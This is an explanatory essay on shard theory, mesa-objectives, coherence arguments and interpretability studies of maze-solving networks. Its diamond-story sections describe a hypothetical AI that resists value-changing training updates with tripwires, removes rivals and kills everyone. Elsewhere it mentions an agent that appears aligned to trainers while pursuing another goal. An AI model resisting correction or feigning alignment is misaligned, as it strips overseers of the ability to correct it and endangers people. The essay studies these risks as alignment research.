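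The planner can do this by tracking when a heuristic activates and what happens next. It can also run imaginary situations through the world model to see how the heuristic responds. If a heuristic consistently pushes some feature of the world towards a certain value, the planner records that value as a goal. The agent can then pursue the goal by any means it can think of, including in situations that would never have activated the heuristic. In time the planner starts to prompt itself instead of relying on the heuristics.

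In a comment, Ruthenis gives the example of someone who camps in a forest at night, hears crunching sounds and feels a sudden alarm. If they work out that the alarm protects them from being ambushed by a predator, they can do many things the alarm alone wouldn't prompt, such as avoiding campsites near a noisy waterfall, watching for movement in the tall grass, and teaching their children to do the same. They can also ignore the alarm in a forest they know has no predators.

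This last ability would make the change a takeover. A reader asked why a shard that cares about people would ever support plans in which people die. Ruthenis answered that it wouldn't, but that its objections would count for less than the planner's interpretation of its goal. If the shard had a blind spot, such as not minding a particular kind of injury, the planner could use it to satisfy some other goal.

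A heuristic's behaviour, like any other, can fit more than one goal. *Value Formation* suggests that the planner would take the goal to be whatever the heuristic controls most directly. A heuristic for chess refers only to chess, so the planner would record a goal of winning at chess rather than whatever made winning useful. The planner might also mistake skills for values. Ruthenis considers whether a knack for folding blankets should count as a value and decides that it is a very weak one.

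Training produced the heuristics and the planner then derived its goals by interpreting them, so those goals are two steps from the base objective. But the extra step needn't take the agent further from that objective. Ruthenis treats the heuristics as imperfect ways of achieving certain goals, and those goals as a stand-in for reward, so an agent that pursues the goals directly should tend to earn more reward than one that only follows the heuristics.

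### A night in a haunted house

Ruthenis defended this picture in an exchange with a commenter who was more sympathetic to shard theory. One example from the exchange is a person with a spider-avoiding shard who decides to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. The person doesn't imagine the night in any detail, so the thought of spiders never comes up, and the shard doesn't activate until they wake up with a spider on their nose. After that, reinforcement may train the shard to steer them away from similar bets.

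According to Ruthenis, someone who has noted "spiders are bad" as an explicit value would do better. They could make "no spiders" a condition of any plan, reason that an abandoned house probably has some, and turn down the bet. The shard itself would play no part in this.

The commenter agreed that a person can't take spiders into account without thinking of them, and that an agent could learn a habit of checking its plans for spiders. But if the check finds some, the agent will just note that the plan involves spiders and continue with it, unless a spider shard or something similar responds. The same shard that activates at the sight of a real spider makes the thought of one uncomfortable.

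That shard also doesn't have to recognize plans about haunted houses, because it responds to the concept, like the baby's juice shard, whether or not the real thing is present. Concepts also activate related concepts. The thought of robbing a jewellery store faintly activates the concept of diamonds, which slightly activates a diamond shard. If the plan then seems better than expected, the brain strengthens the connections that led to it. This process, called temporal-difference learning, would let a shard spread to new contexts before any real reward arrives.

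On this view, planning happens when the shards' output becomes their next input, with no separate planner. Each thought activates some shards, which influence the next thought. The commenter compares this to how a GPT language model writes, adding a little text at a time and taking all the text so far as input. The model uses the same network to write a long argument as to write a single word.

Ruthenis replied with the case of someone who feels sick and has to order a cake for the following week. The thought of cake disgusts them, but they order it because they know they will enjoy it when it arrives. Some part of the mind seems to be choosing a plan by predicting future urges that aren't active yet. Ruthenis expects this part to do more and more of the planning as an agent matures.

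The example doesn't show that shards have become unnecessary. In the version Ruthenis quotes, the person may place the order because they like to think of themselves as sensible and far-sighted, and there could be a shard for that motive too. Ruthenis also describes the part that predicts urges as something like a higher-level shard.

This concession makes the two accounts hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent had one very broad shard that responded to anything the agent had noted as a goal. A shard would still motivate the agent, as the commenter holds, but the agent would plan just as Ruthenis predicts. So even if the commenter is right that there is no separate planner, there might still be an objective for an inspector to find, though the inspector would also have to check that something in the network acts on it.

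The commenter had another objection, which seems stronger to me. Suppose a child notices that at school he feels pulled towards staying quiet and thinks about how hard he is working. It's unclear what he should conclude about his values, because a shard turns situations into tendencies to act and doesn't specify how much hard work would be best. Ruthenis suggested that the planner might decide to maximize hard work or to keep it above a certain level, but wasn't sure how the mechanism would work. A child who only wants to work hard enough can stop for dinner, but if he wants to maximize hard work, he always has a reason to continue.

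They also disagreed about how people behave. The commenter would bet that few children who grow up not wanting to kill and wanting to cheer people up ever abandon those values for a theory, and thought that even philosophically minded adults may adopt utilitarianism in name while still making nearly all their decisions as before. Ruthenis agreed that this describes most people but thought that some, such as effective altruists, do try to act on abstract conclusions, and that a superintelligent AI would too. The exchange does not settle how often such people's motives change, and it would be hard to tell a new motive from a new justification for an old one.

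### A compact algorithm or a mass of know-how

The two agreed that much of their dispute is about how minds implement planning. Ruthenis thinks that training tends to produce a fairly simple search algorithm, roughly the same for every goal, which works on a much more complicated world model. The algorithm can use only knowledge that the world model represents explicitly, so it has to translate a skill into that form before it can plan with it. The commenter thinks that no such compact algorithm exists, that effective planning chains together items from a huge store of facts and skills, and that the parts that plan can't be separated from those that handle social life or taste.

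Experiments could in principle answer this question, and researchers have begun to run them on game-playing networks. Suppose researchers disabled the spider shard in an agent that has also noted that it should avoid spiders. If Ruthenis is right, the agent would still turn down the haunted house, but if the commenter is right, it would notice the spiders and go anyway, unless another shard steered it away. Researchers could also damage whatever seems to do the planning. If that is a single general planner, the damage should impair planning about chess, travel and friendship alike, and leave simple habits intact in all three. If planning is spread through the agent's know-how, the damage should affect some subjects much more than others.

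The results might well fall in between. A reader of *Value Formation* observed that an agent wouldn't need five heuristics that each work out whether it can reach the other side of the room. The heuristics would probably come to share one mechanism for this, and general planning might develop from such sharing. Ruthenis agreed that it could. The planner would then be general but not separate from the shards, so it would be less clear what it meant for the planner to take over from them.

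A takeover might not be permanent either. In the discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' arguments, one parent described a daughter learning logic puzzles. When she starts a new game, she relies on trial and error and often has to backtrack. With practice she recognizes solutions sooner, sometimes as soon as she sees the puzzle. When the puzzles get harder, she has to search again. If this is typical, planning matters most in situations that an agent's habits don't cover, and what it learns in them becomes a new habit.

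### Planning in written steps

The exchange took place before the wide use of reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These models closely fit the commenter's description of planning, since the same network produces every step and then takes it as input. But even without a separate planner outside the network, the network could still have learned a compact planning algorithm that it uses at every step.

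Reasoning models also give Ruthenis's account some support. In a situation quite unlike those in its training, a model can write down that the user doesn't want any files deleted and then check each later step against that sentence. Its weights normally stay fixed while it does this, which rules out the commenter's suggestion that temporal-difference learning extends the shard to the new situation. The concept of deletion could still activate an existing shard, though. *Value Formation* anticipated models that keep thinking with fixed weights, and noted that their heuristics, unlike a person's, couldn't learn new ways to interfere with the planner.

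Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that the ability to store and reread intermediate results would favour mesa-optimizers, because it gives a network more time to compute. A chain of thought provides this ability. It loosens the limit on computation that makes inner search less likely, although each step must still fit within one run of the network.

When OpenAI released its o-series of reasoning models, Ruthenis thought they made Shah's efficiency argument look ironic, because researchers were now excited about spending enormous amounts of computation on a single question. As Ruthenis understood it, the models would generate many lines of thought and discard the bad ones, and changing the prompt or whatever evaluates the results would redirect the whole search. Shah stood by his argument. He had long expected early powerful AI systems to be expensive to run, and he didn't think better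 results from longer thinking showed that a model has an explicit goal that engineers could find and replace. He still seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform the world would have such a goal.

Shah agreed that changing the prompt redirects these models, but noted that this was already true of ordinary chatbots. He said that if it remained true all the way to superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem. The difficult case is a model that appears to take its goal from the prompt while something else influences what it does. A model that adopts a new goal with every prompt may contain a capable planner, but none of those goals is its mesa-objective. An inspector would need to know what leads it to adopt the prompt's goal and when it would pursue a different one, and shards could be part of the answer.

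The forum question *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* asks whether it is time to re-evaluate the theory, now that people can read some of a model's reasoning. One commenter replies that shard theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well, and those of animals better than those of adult humans. The commenter adds that these models aren't maximizers and don't treat reward as their target, but expects both to change by default as models become more intelligent and reflect more on themselves. The questioner had made a similar criticism before, and wondered whether it was a criticism at all, since Chan lists the victory of agentic shards among the theory's own claims. The discussion doesn't analyse any chains of thought, so it adds little evidence about which account of planning is right.

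Such evidence is hard to get, because a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily produce its answer. The model might reach an answer in some other way and write a plausible justification. To test whether the reasoning matters, an experimenter can change the text partway through and let the model continue. Suppose a model planning a trip has written that it must avoid spiders, and the experimenter changes "spiders" to "mice". If the model then rejects a cottage with mice and accepts one with spiders, the written goal is guiding its plan, much as Ruthenis would predict. If it still rejects the cottage with spiders, something in the network that the text doesn't control is responding to spiders.

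The first result would also be compatible with the commenter's view, because some part of the network must be disposed to act on written goals. To test how broad that disposition is, the experimenter could write in goals that the model's training discouraged, such as deceiving the user, and see whether the model pursues them as readily as the goal of avoiding mice. A planner that pursued whatever goal the text contained would pursue both equally readily. If the model drops the deceptive goal or argues against it, learned influences still determine which goals the planning serves. Task difficulty also matters, because a model that can solve an easy problem without writing anything down may ignore an edit that would have misled it on a hard one.

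## Would many values settle into one objective, and would the regress then restart?

An agent that could examine its own values might decide to reorganize them. If it noticed that two of its shards kept favoring plans that interfered with each other, it could change how it makes decisions to prevent this. After enough such changes, it might have one fixed objective for everything it does. This would not require one shard to defeat the rest or a general planner to replace them, because the agent would have chosen the objective itself. An inspector would again have a single objective to look for.

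### Agents with a fixed goal

An agent in this final state is usually called a wrapper-mind, a term from *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. An earlier post by the same author, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, describes the structure. The AI has a single final goal that nothing that happens inside the AI ever changes. Its outermost process is a search for ways to achieve the goal, and this search determines when the AI uses each of its skills. The goal is wrapped around the skills and directs them, but it doesn't explain them, since an AI can't win at chess just by wanting paperclips.

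A wrapper-mind's goal worries nostalgebraist mainly because it can't change, and less because it might be simple. People's values change along with their beliefs. Someone who loves spaceships at eight might love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses at thirty. A wrapper-mind would use the abilities of the thirty-year-old to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship, even after working out how confused that idea was. People became far more capable than other apes without this structure, so nostalgebraist asks why training should produce it in an AI.

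But a changeable goal isn't enough to make an AI safe. One commenter imagines an AI that maximizes paperclips until it sees a walrus in a hat, and then maximizes staples. Its goal can change, but nobody could argue it out of either one. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, agrees that people aren't wrapper-minds. He thinks the real disagreement is about whether AIs that start without a fixed goal would later adopt one, or build other AIs that have one. The standard reason for expecting this is that consistent decision-making seems to require a single goal.

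### Paying to go round in a circle

The argument from consistency often begins with a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one coin for any swap that gets it something it prefers. It starts with A and ten coins, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | Agent now holds | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | 10 |
| C for A | C | 9 |
| B for C | B | 8 |
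| A for B | A | 7 |

The agent has paid three coins to get back to where it started. The trader can repeat the offers until the agent runs out of coins. An agent that ranked everything by a single number couldn't be exploited this way, because A can't score higher than itself.

Coherence arguments extend this idea to choices under uncertainty. An expected utility maximizer gives each possible outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. According to these arguments, any agent that doesn't choose as if it were doing this will, in some situation, give something up for nothing. A capable agent would notice such losses and change itself to avoid them.

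The pump above assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same, that a trader is there to exploit them, and that the agent never looks ahead. Suppose instead that the agent knows all three offers in advance and that the trader leaves after any refusal. Once it holds C, it can see that taking B will lead it to take A. It prefers C to A, so it stops at C. It has paid one coin for something it prefers to what it had. Philosophers have devised more elaborate pumps that also work on some agents that look ahead.

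An agent made of shards needn't have cyclic preferences. The office robot in the earlier example tidies in a littered room and recharges in a corridor, and no trader can profit from that, because the robot is just doing different things in different places. But suppose the robot holds a voucher for an hour's recharging tomorrow. In the littered room, its tidying shard is more active, so it pays a coin to swap the voucher for one hour's tidying tomorrow. In the corridor, it pays another coin to swap back. After ten round trips, it has spent 20 coins and holds the same voucher it started with. The argument is therefore strongest when an agent makes decisions about the same future from different contexts, which an agent that plans far ahead will do constantly.

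### Is there a coherence theorem?

LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* collection includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" and "There are no coherence theorems", by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and a co-author. The second post argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either be representable as an expected utility maximizer or be liable to follow a strategy that is worse than another available to it. The theorems people cite either don't concern such strategies or assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

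An agent's preferences might be incomplete. For example, it might prefer a perfect diamond to a scratched one but have no preference between a dog and either diamond. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the dog and the perfect diamond would prefer the dog to the scratched one. The agent might swap the perfect diamond for the dog and then the dog for the scratched diamond, ending up worse off than if it had refused both swaps. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the perfect diamond for the dog, it refuses the scratched diamond. An agent that follows this rule never pursues a strategy that is worse by its own preferences, even though no utility function represents them.

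One critic replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky uses the term more loosely, roughly for any theorem showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of self-defeating choice can be viewed as consistent in a certain way. Many theorems fit that description, but they don't show that a capable agent must end up with one utility function, which is the claim at issue here.

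Even an agent that maximizes expected utility needn't resemble a paperclip maximizer, since the theorems don't restrict what its utility depends on. For example, a trading program with one consistent utility function could value both making a profit and never deceiving a client.

Thornley's rule makes an agent's choices depend on what it gave up earlier. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* considers whether this matters. One speaker says that competition weeds out systems that others can drain of resources, but that there is no equally strong reason to avoid dependence on the past. The other answers that systems that depend on the past pass up certain gains.

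An example shows how this could happen with shards. Suppose an agent cares about dogs and diamonds, and rejects any trade that either shard opposes. One trade would bring three dogs and cost one diamond, and another would bring three diamonds and cost one dog. The agent rejects both, although together they would have left it with two more of each. It would do better by accepting any trade that increases the total number of dogs and diamonds. More generally, an agent that can randomize among its strategies and never misses a joint gain of this kind acts as if it maximized a weighted sum of its shards' scores. The agent that rejects both trades loses nothing it already had, so the pressure to change comes from the gains it missed.

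### The diamond story

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* follows one AI until it makes a deal like this. Its designers only want it to make a lot of diamonds, a goal Turner chose to avoid the complexity of human values. The story therefore counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone.

The AI begins by learning to predict data about the world and to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds. Its trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond. To stop it from learning to approach shiny things in general, they sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object, and penalize it for going near. Later they offer it gambles, penalizing it for taking two diamonds for certain and rewarding it for taking a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so these rewards strengthen whatever makes the AI favour the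 larger expected number.

Once the AI understands its own training, it guards against updates that would make it care less about diamonds, for instance by setting tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself when its values shift. By this stage it has separate shards for acquiring, producing, seeing and being near diamonds. It also has shards for power and games, and weaker ones for reward and human approval.

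These shards still conflict. For example, a nearby diamond might activate the shard for seeing diamonds, so the AI goes to look at it and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. It could have acquired those first and looked at the nearby one afterwards. The AI therefore rewrites its own decision-making to remove such conflicts, in what Turner calls a values handshake. It ends up with a single utility function that is active in every context and that it does not want to change. The function covers diamonds acquired, time spent near them, power, games won and so on.

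Shards can bid for or against a change to the AI's decision rule as they would for any other plan, so the handshake doesn't require person-like agents bargaining inside the AI. A shard that isn't active at the time has no influence, so the outcome may depend on what the AI is thinking about when it reflects.

The gambles also weaken the story as evidence about reflection. The trainers deliberately rewarded the AI for maximizing an expected number, and Turner says the resulting shard largely controls the AI by the time of the handshake. An AI without that training might reconcile its values differently.

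### Would the diamonds survive reflection?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had posed the diamond problem, doubted almost every stage of Turner's story. He argued that rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds would produce one that approaches diamonds, not one that thinks. If the trainers added tasks that required thought, he said, the rewards would also instill goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his training tasks do require thought, since they include chess and difficult mazes, and that it would be fine if some of the AI's values concerned understanding the world.

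Soares also expected the AI to value things that resemble diamonds or often appear with them, such as glitter or stones cut in a certain style. Turner called this one of his main worries, but thought fairly simple measures could deal with it. He also asked why the AI would value these things instead of diamonds, when it could value both.

Their most important disagreement was about reflection. Soares argued that the result depends heavily on how an agent settles its internal conflicts. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this might conclude that they should care about people they can't see, or just as easily that they needn't care about anyone more than they would in the abstract. The stronger feeling doesn't always win, either. A person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group, and feels only slightly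 uneasy about it, may still stop after thinking it over.

Turner answered that an agent that makes decisions mainly by how many diamonds they lead to won't choose a utility function that leads to fewer. He agreed that reflection is sensitive in some ways and that the subject needs much more work, such as a mathematical theory of coalitions among values. On the example of mockery, he said that a shard must be active during reflection and across many contexts to last. A strong but narrow shard that directly conflicts with several others may well disappear. Shards that only compete for resources can more easily share them, as when one type of comet is better for making staples and another for making diamonds.

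This answers part of the objection. The AI won't knowingly trade away its diamonds if the diamond shard is guiding the choice, but Soares doubted that the diamond shard would be guiding it. Another commenter suggested that the shards most tied to planning and self-examination, such as ones for gaining power or doing science, would have most of the influence. The AI would see the others as urges to plan around, much as someone who wants ice cream whenever they see it doesn't regard eating ice cream as a basic moral good.

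John Wentworth also questioned whether training would spread influence evenly among the shards. He suggested that shards that closely match what the trainers actually reward might gain exponentially more weight than the rest. Suppose a shard's weight halves for each bit by which it departs from a perfect match. Three shards that are off by zero, three and six bits would then have about 88, 11 and 1 per cent of the weight. If the trainers sometimes mistook good imitations for diamonds, the dominant shard might favour whatever fools them. Wentworth later said his argument didn't depend on the exponential form, because several other conditions would also lead an AI to care about what was rewarded instead of what was intended.

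Turner thinks a wider spread is more likely, and he sees this as good news. His best guess is that each shard's share in a handshake is roughly proportional to its strength, once it is strong enough to count. Having more shards would then make it more likely that at least one favours something good. He would much rather be sure of a tenth of the future than have a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Wentworth objected that human values may not be safe to divide in this way, citing Yudkowsky's argument that a world designed without regard to boredom would be a dystopia.

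Soares also objected that MIRI posed the problem to find out how to aim a mind reliably at a chosen target, and that training an AI around diamonds and hoping it works wouldn't teach anyone how to do that. Turner said he hadn't tried to solve that version and thought it was a poor problem to choose, because he doubted that an agent's values would ever settle on diamonds alone.

### A utility function made to serve the agent

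Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory, asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected utility maximizer. Turner said that a wide range of such agents would, but called this "a somewhat mild statement". The agent makes the utility function to serve the values it already has.

He imagines caring about both dogs and diamonds. If his dog shard makes him daydream at work, he ends up with fewer dogs as well as fewer diamonds, so both shards would favour a way of deciding that avoided this. But they wouldn't favour a utility function that would foreseeably lead to a universe tiled with tiny objects that barely count as dogs and diamonds. Whatever function he adopted should therefore lead to fairly normal results, or at least not to foreseeably bad ones. He also wouldn't waste effort becoming consistent in strange situations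 he never expected to encounter.

Pope makes a similar point in a comment on nostalgebraist's post. He thinks people dislike expected utility maximizers because the famous examples have such simple goals. For humans, maximizing expected utility would look like following a joint policy negotiated among all their varied values.

Wei Dai agreed that a chosen function should give normal results but raised three worries. The shards might mistakenly choose a bad function, since individual shards needn't be very clever. The function might suit the AI but not people. And competition might force AIs to become more like optimizers before they were ready, or to build other AIs that were more competitive but riskier.

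The first worry matters most if the agent can't correct its mistake. Turner's safeguard works only against results that the agent foresees when it makes the choice. Suppose it writes "dogs" into its function using a description that fits every dog it has met, and later discovers that it could manufacture something that fits the description but isn't a dog. If the old dog shard still has influence, the agent may hesitate and revise the function. If the function has replaced the shard, the agent no longer has a value that weighs against manufacturing the thing. nostalgebraist saw this danger in a goal that can't grow.

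Turner has described the function in both ways. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* quotes him calling utility a "measuring stick" that is useful in certain situations, and saying that an agent that uses one need not apply the same function everywhere. But the AI in his diamond story adopts a function that is active in every context and that it doesn't want to change. His reassurance is much more convincing for the first kind of function.

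*Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that the permanent kind is unlikely. It defines strong coherence as having final goals that never change or, more formally, as maximizing the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. No known animal is like this. Mammals value play, friendship and love for their own sake, although these evolved because they helped with survival and reproduction. The post accepts that agents avoid plainly wasteful choices, but argues that they do so by adjusting values that remain changeable. It presents all this as low-confidence speculation. Animals may also be a poor guide, because none can rewrite its own brain.

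An agent that could do so would have reasons to prefer a permanent function. Wei Dai thought that an explicit function representing both shards would best guarantee that they never interfered with each other again, even in unforeseen situations. It would also let the agent merge easily with similar agents. An answer to the question *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* adds that an expected utility maximiser may be nearly stable when it reflects on or modifies itself. An agent whose shards could still overrule its function would have to give up some of this stability.

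The diamond story illustrates Wei Dai's second worry, because everyone dies and yet nothing has gone wrong by the AI's standards. An outcome that is normal by the standards of an AI's shards will look normal to people only if those shards already resemble human values closely enough.

Turner's story avoids the third worry because the AI removes its possible rivals before it reorganizes its values, and can then take its time. An AI with rivals might have to settle on a function early, while it still understood its own values poorly. It might also choose a function for making it an effective bargainer or making its threats credible, rather than for serving dogs and diamonds. So Turner's claim seems mild for an agent that is intelligent, unhurried and able to change its mind, but not for one that has to choose quickly and permanently.

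### Is a self-made objective a mesa-objective?

Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not depend on how a network acquired its objective. If Turner's AI writes its utility function into its own weights and uses it to compare plans, the function is a mesa-objective. But if the AI only adjusts its habits so that they no longer conflict, there may be no search and therefore no mesa-objective, even though an economist could write down a function that describes its choices.

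The objective's origin does affect how likely it is to match the base objective. Training repeatedly tests an ordinary mesa-objective, at least on the training tasks. In Turner's story, training selects the shards, and the AI then selects the objective by a standard that the trainers never see. The AI may do this after it has prevented training from changing its values, in which case no reward will correct the result.

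*In defense of wrapper-minds* argues that training pressure favours agents that pursue whatever it rewards. If so, strong enough training might guarantee the right function. One reply is that training stops changing an agent whenever there is little left for it to update, and such an agent need not want what the trainers reward. It may have stopped exploring, learned to avoid rewards or broken out of the training process. It may also be a wrapper-mind that pursues something else but behaves as the trainers want.

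Timing also makes attribution harder, as it does when values merge in Ngo's account. In Turner's story, a single objective exists only after the handshake, when no people are left to look for it. To learn anything useful in time, an inspector would have to predict which function the shards would settle on, and Soares and Turner couldn't agree on how to do that even for an invented AI.

### The next handover

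The alignment problem that Turner's AI faces extends to its successors, including the versions of itself that further training would produce and any new version it deliberately writes.

Suppose the AI has settled on a utility function and trains a successor by rewarding it according to that function. If reward is only a chisel, the successor should develop its own shards, which might later settle on a different function, and the same can happen when the second AI trains a third. The chisel view was meant to show that no objective passes from trainer to network, but this would be a problem for an AI that wants to pass its objective on.

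The change in each generation could be small. Suppose the first AI's function gives diamonds 80 per cent of the weight and power 20 per cent. Suppose also that, because power is useful in more of the training tasks, each successor's ratio of power to diamonds is one and a half times its predecessor's. Power's share would then rise to 27, 36, 46 and 56 per cent over four successors. Each AI could examine its successor and find it fairly similar to itself, yet the fourth successor gives power more weight than diamonds. Unlike the earlier calculation about handovers, this one doesn't require any handover to fail outright.

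The AI could avoid retraining by copying the function into its successor. That would preserve the formula but not necessarily its meaning. Turner asks what would happen to an AI that thought of itself as a robot and then discovered it was running across a server farm. It might no longer be clear what being near a diamond meant for that AI. A more capable successor will probably understand the world in new terms, so someone has to translate the old function into those terms.

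Besides having backups and test copies, Turner's AI has an advantage over people because its successors will be modified versions of itself, whereas people have to align minds whose architecture is quite different from their own. It can also reject any change it can't interpret. But it would give up much of its advantage if it designed a new architecture, and competition might leave it little choice. Rejecting every change it couldn't interpret might also make it improve too slowly to keep up with competitors.

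An AI that never settled on one function would have a different problem, because it would have nothing compact to pass on to a successor. In his interview with AXRP, Pope compares two ways of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but the painter also reproduces things that nobody thought to record, such as the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint. Pope uses this to argue that people should give AIs values by imitating the process that gave people theirs. A shard-based AI might similarly repeat its own training to produce a successor, but a more capable network trained in the same way might not end up with the same balance of values.

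Such an AI could also build a wrapper-mind without becoming one. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post sketched a program that repeatedly queries an all-knowing adviser for the computer instruction that will lead to the most paperclips, then executes it. Pope agreed that this would be easy for anyone who already had an adviser able to pursue any goal it was given. He doubted that training would produce such an adviser, because he expected a system that learns to pursue many goals to end up with many goals of its own. If he is wrong, an AI with no single objective could still build a successor that has one, and an inspector who correctly found no single objective in the first AI would have learned very little about its successor.

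## What have researchers found inside small trained networks?

Argument alone can't settle whether training gives a network one objective, several or none. Since 2023, researchers have examined the insides of several networks whose tasks are simple enough to show what individual parts do. Most of these networks play games on a grid, so it's easy to see where the agent is heading and whether an edit to the network has changed its course.

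The researchers mainly use two methods. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained separately to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. To find out, researchers use the second method, which is to change the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

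### Cheese in the corner

After moving from theory to experiments, Turner supervised *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters, and its input is a small image of the whole maze. During training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares in the top-right corner, and the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching it.

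Mini and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. These mazes have only one route between any two squares, so the routes to the cheese and the corner usually start out the same and split at what the paper calls the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of about 5,000 mazes with such a square.

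Always guessing that the agent would go for the cheese would be right in 71.4 per cent of mazes. A statistical model that used three distances was right in 82.4 per cent. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was many steps from the decision square, far from that square in a straight line, or far from the top-right corner.

The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because an agent that can't walk through walls should respond only to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it, much as a donut within reach activates a donut shard. The evidence is fairly thin. Removing the straight-line distance to the decision square lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. Across 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, greater straight-line distance made the agent less likely to go for the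 cheese in nine, made no difference in three and made it more likely in one. The distance between the cheese and the corner matters much more, and removing it lowers accuracy to 75.9 per cent.

About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of activations, called channels. In 11 of them, the activations were high wherever the cheese was. To test these 11 channels, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, though they must carry some other information too.

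The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768. The agent then often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured control as the average probability, at each step, of the move that leads to a chosen square. In 13×13 mazes this was 0.647 with one edited activation and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at each step would walk straight to a square ten steps away only about 1.3 per cent of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also respond to it.

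### Several goals, or one learned badly?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several context-dependent goals. But it might have only one goal, reaching the cheese, and be bad at locating it. The cheese was always near the corner in training, so the network might go there by default and change course only when it detects a strong enough signal of cheese elsewhere.

One experiment supports the idea of separate influences. The researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there. Making both edits at once produced both effects, so the edits apparently don't interfere with each other, as one would expect if the network had two shards.

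However, subtracting the cheese vector usually made the agent behave as if the maze had no cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. The edit therefore seems to change whether the network registers cheese at a certain place, and may not affect how much the agent wants it. The same doubt applies to the 11 channels, since editing them may change where the agent goes without changing how much it wants the cheese.

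The agent can see and reach the cheese but often goes elsewhere, so it doesn't pursue cheese consistently. Its behaviour roughly matches Turner's informal prediction about the maze with a red exit. As in that case, though, a single score that counted closeness to both the cheese and the corner could produce the same choices. The experiment therefore shows that the agent's behaviour depends on context in the way shard theory describes, but not that the network lacks an overall criterion.

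### Three keys and a gem

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends the maze study to a game with several targets. The agent must collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. When the experimenter removed all the locks, the agent no longer needed the keys to reach the gem, but it still went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

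In this network, the same channels respond to all four targets, at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52 per cent of the time.

Strongly negative activations probably mark the areas the agent still has to visit. They rise towards zero as it collects each item, so raising them all imitates a later stage of the game. In a maze with four arms, zeroing the activations in three arms sent the agent down the fourth every time. The agent seems to have learned a routine, and the edits move it to a different stage. However, the added offsets may not change targets the way the network normally does, and most of the results come from one network at one point in its training.

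### Sums by rules of thumb

The maze agents can succeed with rough tendencies, but arithmetic requires an exact answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) finds that a language model can produce one using a large collection of heuristics. Many of the important neurons respond to a simple property of the numbers or the result, such as whether the result is between 150 and 180, or its remainder when divided by some number.

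A made-up example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. For 91 + 63, suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours even numbers, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Only 154, 164 and 174 satisfy all three. Adding a fourth neuron that favours results from 140 to 160 leaves only 154, the correct answer, even though no neuron has added the digits or carried.

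The model uses partly different neurons for different operations. For each operation, the study picked out the 3,200 most important neurons. On average, two operations share about 2,240 of these, or 54 per cent of the distinct neurons in their two sets. A follow-up, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), finds similar heuristics within a more orderly structure. For example, one neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 belongs to a circuit that produces the hundreds digit, and one that responds to even results belongs to the circuit for the units digit. That analysis is small and qualitative, but it suggests a network can have both heuristics and an organized procedure.

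These neurons aren't shards, because they don't steer an agent towards anything, and the model learned mostly by predicting text. But they do show that researchers have to look inside a network to prove that it runs a compact algorithm, even if its answers are exact and it generalizes fairly well.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead helps a great deal. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement, without a built-in simulator. The network passes information through its three layers three times before each move.

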